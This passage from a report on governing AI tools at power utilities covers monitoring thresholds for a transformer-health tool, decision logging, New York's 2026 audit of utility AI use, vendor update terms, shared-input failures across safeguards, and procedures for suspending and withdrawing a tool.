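| Approvals faster than a check takes, per month | 3% | 10% | 25% |
| Approved plans that cause a breach the check missed | 0 | | 1 |

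Most of these results arrive within hours or days. The last one justifies immediate suspension because both the tool and its check have failed, and nobody yet knows how many other plans have the same flaw. When staff approve too many proposals too quickly, the fault is in the working arrangements rather than the model, so the remedy may be fewer proposals or another person on shift.

Tight limits also cause false alarms. If each of seven measures has a 1% chance of crossing its investigation limit by chance in any week, the company will carry out about four needless investigations a year. That is tolerable, but needless suspensions would soon make staff ignore the limits. For measures expressed as percentages, the company can require two bad periods in a row before it suspends the tool, although it would then react later to real problems.

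### A monitoring table for a transformer tool

The expected alert values come from the earlier example of 1,000 transformers, in which a second test confirmed about 13 of 59 alerts and 8 of those 13 were real.

| Measure | Known after | Normal | Investigate | Suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers with missing or late gas data | A day | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| Gap between gas sensor and laboratory sample | Weeks | 10% | 25% | 50%, for that transformer |
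| Alerts that a second test confirms | Months | 22% | 15% | 8% |
| Confirmed alerts where inspection finds a serious fault | A year or more | 62% | 45% | 30% |
| Serious faults in 50 inspections of unflagged transformers | Years | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Failures in service that the tool did not flag | Years | 1 in 10 | Every one | 2 in a row |

The last measure matters most and takes longest. Suppose a company has 500 transformers and 0.5% fail each year, which is 2.5 failures. If the tool really flags 90% of failures in advance, the number needed to estimate that share to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, is

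n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.1² ≈ 35

At 2.5 failures a year, it takes 14 years to observe 35. If the vendor updates the model every year, each version will be in service for only two or three failures. Repairs reduce the evidence further, as in the earlier example of 59 inspected transformers.

CISA gives a fictional example of a maintenance tool for an industrial generator, with targets that include warning of failures 30 days ahead and cutting downtime by 25%. Such targets suit equipment that breaks down often. Transformers rarely fail, so the downtime target could be met in a single year by chance. The example lists premature replacement as the risk of a wrong prediction but omits missed failures, which can be far worse for a transformer.

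CISA also suggests watching the tool's predictions for outliers, which is more useful here because engineers don't have to wait for outcomes. If a tool that usually flags about five transformers a month flags 20, either many more transformers than usual have problems or something has happened to the data or the model. Engineers can also test each new version on stored gas records from past failures, provided those records were not in its training data. A company with few failures of its own could pool records with others.

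### What a log must hold

When a decision goes wrong, investigators need to know what the tool did and what the person could have known at the time. In the three-node example, where the tool proposed moving 30 MW and a 40 MW move was necessary, a complete record might look like this:

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Input data | State estimate from 14:02, its fit to the measurements and the readings it rejected |
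| Model version | Version number, settings and, for a language model, its full instructions |
| Proposal | Move 30 MW from node 1 to node 2 |
| Physical-model run | Solver version, limits and outages tested; 210 MW on line 1-2 after losing line 1-3, against a limit of 200 MW |
| Explanation shown | A copy of the screen, including any other plans and their order |
| Time available | 11 minutes left when the proposal appeared; the operator used four |
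| Person's choice | Changed to 40 MW, with name and reason |
| Result | 167 MW measured on line 1-3 at 14:15, with no new breach |

CISA recommends logging timestamps, inputs and outputs, and giving the AI an identity distinct from any human user's, so that nobody confuses its actions with an operator's. This is the minimum needed to reconstruct the tool's behaviour, but judging the operator's decision fairly also requires a record of what was on the screen and how much time the operator had. The company should also log the proposals that operators reject, or it cannot study overrides.

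A version number alone is not enough to reproduce an output. Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, attributes the difficulty to the fact that models can answer differently each time and depend on data, configurations and policies. The company therefore has to store each output rather than rely on a rerun. It can test the log by picking an old decision at random every few months and asking someone who was not on shift to reconstruct it.

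Many utilities might fail that test. In an October 2026 article for the trade news site Utility Dive, Wilden quotes an expert who believes most utilities couldn't trace an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons afterwards. This is one person's judgement, so it can't establish how many utilities have the problem, but whether they can trace these things is the right question to ask them.

### New York's audit

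New York's regulators opened an audit of AI use by electric, gas and water utilities on 17 September 2026 (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). The order gives utilities 60 days to file an inventory of every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies and procedures (Utility Dive, *AI in the Power Sector*). The Public Service Commission will then compare those procedures with commonly accepted frameworks for AI governance. Utilities must report twice a year and state what kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI (The News International, 2026, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*).

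The order's definition of AI covers systems that make predictions or recommendations as well as decisions, so it includes load forecasters and maintenance tools. The European Commission's draft examples mostly leave these out of the high-risk class. The regulators' concerns include hallucinations, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", which are reasons for an inquiry and not findings about any utility. The first inventories were due in mid-November.

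An inventory would show which AI tools a utility has, perhaps including some its managers had forgotten, but not whether staff can reconstruct a decision. To check that, regulators could choose one past recommendation from each utility and ask for the complete record.

### Updates, confidential models and corrupted data

Any change to a tool can alter its advice, including retraining, a new data feed, different line limits or a reworded instruction to a language model. CISA encourages companies to keep refining models with new operational data, which is reasonable only if they repeat the tests after each refinement.

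A re-test should compare individual answers as well as averages. Suppose a new version answers 40 of 1,000 stored cases differently, 30 of them better and 10 worse. The average has improved, but if all 10 worse answers involve outages on the same weak connection, the company should exclude that area from the release or reject the update. The new version can then run in shadow mode while the old one stays in service.

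None of this is possible if the vendor changes the model without notice. The contract should require notice of every update, the right to delay it and a way to restore the previous version. CISA also wants vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice, and wants customers to control when AI features are on. Small companies may struggle to obtain such terms. Stewart and colleagues add that a vendor may not last as long as the equipment, so the contract should cover what happens to the model and its records if the vendor closes.

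Vendors often keep a model's workings confidential. Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that under EU law the organisation obliged to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. A grid company can still store every input and output and test the model from outside. It can also require the vendor to preserve each version and open it to investigators after an accident. If the vendor refuses, the company should use the tool only where an independent check exists. A confidential redispatch tool is therefore easier to accept than a confidential predictor of transformer failures, because its output is easier to check.

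Corrupted data can come from a broken sensor, a clerical mistake or deliberate tampering. Whatever the cause, staff first compare the data with an independent source, stop using the affected feed and halt any retraining on it. If the model has already learned from bad records, correcting the feed won't repair it, so the company needs a version of the model from before the corruption.

### How three safeguards can fail as one

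A dispatch proposal may pass through three safeguards: the limits built into the tool, the power-flow check and the operator, who watches the display. Suppose each misses 5% of dangerous proposals. If their errors are unrelated, the share that passes all three is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125%

That is one in 8,000. If 1% of dangerous proposals arise from a wrong switch position in the state estimate, which all three use, those all get through and the total rises to about 1.01%, or one in 99. Even if the power-flow check were perfect in every other respect, one in 100 would still get through.

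In the earlier three-node example, the grid model showed line 1-2 as closed when it was open, so the solver passed a 40 MW move that overloaded line 1-3. If the tool and the display use the same data as the solver, all three agree and the operator approves the move. A meter on line 1-3 reads correctly, but the state estimator may reject that reading as faulty because it conflicts with the incorrect grid model.

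The monitoring table can fail in the same way. If the engineer uses the same wrong grid model to score the tool, dangerous proposals count as successes and every figure looks normal.

Engineers can find such weaknesses by listing what each safeguard depends on, including its measurements, grid model, software, communications and vendor, and looking for anything that appears more than once. The inventory CISA recommends, which covers AI components and whatever relies on them, is a good starting point. Stewart and colleagues rightly recommend redundancy against systemic failure, but duplicates that share an input add little. For example, a second solver does not help if it reads the same switch positions as the first.

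Useful independent checks are often simple. The display can show raw meter readings beside the estimated flows and mark readings that the estimator has rejected. An operator can phone the substation or the neighbouring grid company, as MISO's engineer did in 2003. For a transformer, a thermometer on the tank can reveal an error in the oil sensor that supplies the AI, the heat model and the screen. CISA suggests training staff to validate AI output with other sensors and even their own senses. Engineers should also enter a wrong switch position in the simulator and check whether it triggers an alarm.

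### Withdrawing the tool

CISA advises companies to set thresholds for returning to systems without AI. The suspension limits in the two monitoring tables serve this purpose. The company should also suspend a tool, even an accurate one, if its independent check stops working, the log has gaps, the fallback is unavailable or staff can no longer work without the tool. In the last two cases, the company has to restore the fallback or the staff's skills before it switches the tool off, and require extra checks until then.

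Suspending an AI tool is hardest during a storm or heatwave, when its inputs are most likely to be unfamiliar and operators most want help. The manager can decide beforehand which of its tasks to suspend first. A dispatch tool might stop proposing switching but continue to display overloads, as long as a separate calculation confirms them.

After switching the tool off, staff cancel any proposals not yet carried out and recheck plans already under way. They also trace which decisions relied on the tool's earlier outputs. A withdrawn forecasting tool may have influenced tomorrow's generation schedule, and engineers may have postponed an inspection because of a withdrawn transformer-health tool. A person needs to review both decisions.

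Once the reviewer knows why a suspended tool failed, the tool should go through the same steps as a new one, starting in shadow mode. If nobody can find the cause, good results over the following month do little to justify releasing it again, because the conditions that caused the failure may not have recurred. To withdraw a tool permanently, the company removes its access rights and data feeds and checks that no other software still uses its output. The company should keep the model and logs for as long as a decision based on them could matter, which for a power transformer may be decades.
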